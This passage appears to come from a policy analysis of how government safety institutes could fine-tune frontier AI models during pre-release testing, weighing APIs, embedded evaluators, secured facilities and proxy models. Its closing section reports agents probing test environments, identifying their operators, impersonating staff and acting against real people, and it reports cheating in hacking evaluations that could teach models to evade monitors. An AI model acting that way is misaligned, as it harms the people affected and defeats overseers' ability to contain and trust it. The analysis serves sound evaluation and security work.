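| The weights run in a secured government or neutral facility | The facility, which has a copy | Possibly only the institute | Nearly everything, including repeat runs | No published case with closed weights |

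Developers' main objection to any of these is likely to be security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, lists seven risks of giving outsiders access: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. It classes fine-tuning as "write" access because fine-tuning changes the model's internals instead of only reading them. The paper, which Google supported, covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. Most of the risks would be much the same for an institute, though manipulation looks minor here because a training job can change a copy of the model instead of the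 original.

### Training on the developer's computers

The least disruptive option for a developer is to run the training itself. The institute sends a file of examples with instructions, the developer trains a copy of the model, and the institute tests that copy through an ordinary connection. But if the copy scores no higher than the original, the institute can't tell whether the model has reached its limit or the developer's engineers trained it poorly.

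A tester could check whether the developer trained on the file by hiding invented facts in it. Suppose she adds 20 such facts to 300 solved hacking problems. If the copy can recite 19 of them, the developer did train on the file, even if the copy's hacking score hasn't changed. But memorising facts is much easier than learning to hack, so the training may still have been too light to improve that score. She would learn more by asking the developer to give its previous model the same training, provided she already knew roughly how much that model should improve.

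Developers may eventually be able to prove mathematically that they trained a model exactly as instructed. Charnock and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. They think these tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations. Even then, a proof would not show whether the instructions were any good.

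With a fine-tuning API, the tester can investigate this herself by changing the size of the training steps, removing half the examples, or training on a skill she knows the model can learn. The developer still holds the weights and can limit what she does. Charnock and colleagues borrow safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what an evaluator needs, and audit trails recording who connected and what they did.

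The audit trail would conflict with the institute's wish that developers not log its tests, because a full record of a training job includes the training examples. As a compromise, the developer could log the time, the account and the amount of computing used, but not the content. This would require the developer to trust the institute not to train the model for another purpose, and the institute to trust the developer not to look at the examples.

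Setting up an API for an unreleased model also takes work, at a time when engineers are busy preparing a launch. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may lack staff with the time or experience to implement the safeguards. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and following common standards, so the parties spend less time negotiating. A developer that already sells fine-tuning for its older models would have a considerable head start.

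### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators directly into AI companies, and OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access".

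CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Neither CNA nor UA.News reports a right to train models or gives terms for OpenAI's promise.

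The comparison with Anthropic's risk teams might still imply a right to fine-tune. Anthropic has used fine-tuning in its own tests for dangerous abilities, so METR's staff could plausibly ask to use the same tools. Keeping the architecture secret wouldn't prevent fine-tuning, since someone can submit examples and settings without knowing how the model is built, though it would rule out methods designed around the model's internal structure.

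Anthropic named SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, but no government institutes. It was also in early talks with several other organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic has likened its approach to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks, UA.News reported. The comparison is a little generous, because bank inspectors have legal powers, while METR is there by invitation, as staff from the British or American institute would be.

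An institute working inside the company could check a training run closely, but might not be able to tell the public what it found. CNA describes three tiers of access. METR is in the highest and can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrowly defined redactions that it can publicly question. SecureBio is in the lowest and needs permission to publish. If an institute on SecureBio's terms trained a model and discovered a dangerous ability, it would have to ask the developer before publishing anything about it.

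Redactions can matter a good deal even when an evaluator has generous terms. METR published a separate review of Anthropic's research in November, based on internal data and interviews with staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A developer could give the same reasons for redacting a training method that sharply raised a model's hacking score.

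Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. This concern applies particularly to the UK institute, which tests models from most of the leading developers. It could assign separate staff to each company, but specialists who can train a frontier model well are probably too scarce for that.

### A copy in a secured facility

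In all the arrangements so far, the developer could read the institute's training data, which is a problem if that data is secret. In a facility run by a government or a neutral host, the developer would deliver a copy of the weights and the institute would bring its own data. The institute could also repeat a training run months later, and would keep its retrained models if the developer withdrew from voluntary testing. The developer would bear most of the extra risk of theft, so it might insist on the kind of physical controls that Charnock and colleagues list, such as screened personnel and escorts.

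Training also needs far more memory than running a model. At two bytes per weight, a hypothetical model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. A common way of fine-tuning all the weights also stores gradients, running averages of past gradients and a more precise copy of the weights. This brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes for the same model, before counting intermediate calculations. Training only a small set of added weights would need much less memory, but the facility would still need software that works with the developer's model, and that software may also be secret.

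A secure enclave might avoid some of the exposure. This is a protected area of a processor that can run a program while hiding its contents from the machine's owner. The developer would load the weights and the institute would load the data, and neither could read the other's material. But enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, according to Charnock and colleagues, so a developer could end the test by disconnecting. A retrained model can also repeat parts of its training data. If that data was secret, the institute would have to keep the new weights secret too, even from the developer.

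For most purposes, a fine-tuning API on a pre-release version looks like the best compromise. The developer doesn't have to hand over its weights, and the institute can run enough of its own experiments to judge a negative result. A secured facility seems worth the trouble mainly when the training data is too sensitive for the developer to see.

### What fits in five days and in twenty

How much training an institute can do depends heavily on the time it has. The durations below are assumptions for a supervised fine-tuning run with fairly short tests, where the tester wrote most of her examples before the model arrived and the API starts each job immediately.

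| Step | 5 working days | 20 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the original model and reading its failures | 1 day | 2 days |
| Finishing the training data | 1 day | 3 days |
| Training | 1 day for one run | 4 days for four runs |
| Re-running the tests | 1 day | 4 days |
| Studying results and changing settings between runs | None | 2 days |
| Checking the findings and reporting | 1 day | 4 days |
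| Reserve for a failed job | None | 1 day |

A tester with five days can do one training run, and if it fails, she has no result from training. With twenty days, she can do four. She might start with her planned settings, then try a different step size, then test the same procedure on an older model to confirm that it works, and finally run whichever combination looks best.

These budgets are sensitive to small delays. Suppose the developer runs the jobs itself and takes two extra days on each one to screen the data and find free computers. The five-day plan then needs seven days. In the 20-day plan, the fixed steps (the original test, the data and the report) take nine days, which leaves 11 for rounds of training, testing and study. Each round now takes 4.5 days instead of 2.5, so only two fit.

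Long tests have a similar effect. Zero Energy, for example, typically took GPT-6 Astra nearly two days. If each round of testing took two days instead of one, the short plan would again need seven days, and the long plan would again fit only two rounds.

Submitting several jobs at once would help. Even in a five-day window, a tester with enough computing power could try three step sizes on the same day and use her development tasks to choose between them. But she couldn't use what she learned from one failed run to fix the others before they started. If all three fail because the examples were in the wrong format, she won't find out until the fourth day.

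### Training on an earlier version

The AI Security Institute's 2024 idea of testing earlier "proxy" models would give an institute more time. If a developer supplied an unfinished version 25 working days before launch and the final one five days before, the institute could, on the assumptions above, complete four training runs on the proxy in the first 20 days. It could then use the last five to repeat the most successful run on the final model.

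The institute has since tested early versions of several models, including early checkpoints of Mythos 5 and, according to the AI Security Institute's list of its work, a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The institute may not have thought of these versions as proxies, but the tests suggest that developers are sometimes willing to share a model before it is finished.

The weakness of a proxy is that the developer keeps training the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute's training raises a proxy's score on a hacking test from 25% to 45%, and that a score of 50% would alarm the government. The developer then spends three weeks improving the model's programming skills, and the final version scores 30% before the institute trains it. Adding the proxy's 20-point gain gives an estimate of 50%, but the two versions may not respond equally to training, so the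 real figure could easily be 38% or 65%.

Any definition of a sufficiently similar proxy should probably include how it responds to training. If training on the same examples with the same settings raises the proxy's and the unreleased model's scores by about the same amount, the institute has some reason to believe that its other findings on the proxy carry over. If not, the findings from its four weeks of testing may not apply to the model that people will use.

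A worrying result on a proxy is more useful than a reassuring one. It gives the developer several weeks to respond, and further training is more likely to strengthen a dangerous ability than to remove it. A reassuring result is weaker evidence about the final model, which may have gained the ability in later training.

Earlier access also leaves the model exposed to theft for longer. Time-bound access is one of the security principles that Hurel and colleagues apply to testing, and a proxy arrangement could extend access from one week to five. An unfinished version may also lack some of its refusal training, which would make it more useful to a thief.

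### Securing a more dangerous model

If training makes a model more dangerous, the tester has to protect the trained model accordingly, as the AI Security Institute recognised in 2024. The training file may need as much protection, because a few hundred expert solutions to hacking or virology problems would be useful to anyone with a capable open model.

In 2024 the institute's defences were mostly against leaks and intruders. It divided staff into groups with named members who could access only what they needed, used code names for each major company and each pre-release test, and regularly hired people to try to break into its systems. These measures are sensible but give limited protection against the model itself. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the organisation by name, worked out who was operating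 it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

The July 2026 incident, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, was more serious. UK AISI says its staff stopped the related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. The institute then paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations until about the end of September, and GPT-6 Astra was released during the pause. A tester's security failure can therefore use up the time available for testing, just as a developer's delay can.

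On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work. It had added the network controls and live monitoring it had promised, and had reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. It called this the first phase of the work. Later that month, AISI (2026) stated the underlying principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

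Other evaluators have had similar trouble. Also in October, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, agents in an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed a research group's website and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data.

Keeping the weights with the developer doesn't solve this problem, because an agent acts through whatever tools the tester connects to it. Reinforcement learning would make it worse. A training run can involve thousands of attempts, compared with 122 in the July evaluation, so even rare misbehaviour would have many chances to occur. Training also strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. If an agent gets full marks for a right answer it obtained by breaking the rules, training will make it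 more likely to break them again. The tester would then have a more dangerous model and a score that overstates the model's skill.

Real-time monitoring could stop such an attempt and give it a score of zero. This would probably reduce the cheating, but the model might learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The tester would need people to read a sample of successful attempts, and would need to keep the training environment cut off from the internet even when the monitor reports nothing.

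She also has to decide what to do with the retrained model afterwards. Deleting it removes a hazard, but then nobody can re-examine a disputed result. Charnock and colleagues value lasting access to the same version of a model because it lets others repeat a test. The institute could delete the retrained copy and securely store the training file and settings, while the developer keeps the original version. The institute could then repeat the training if somebody challenged its findings.
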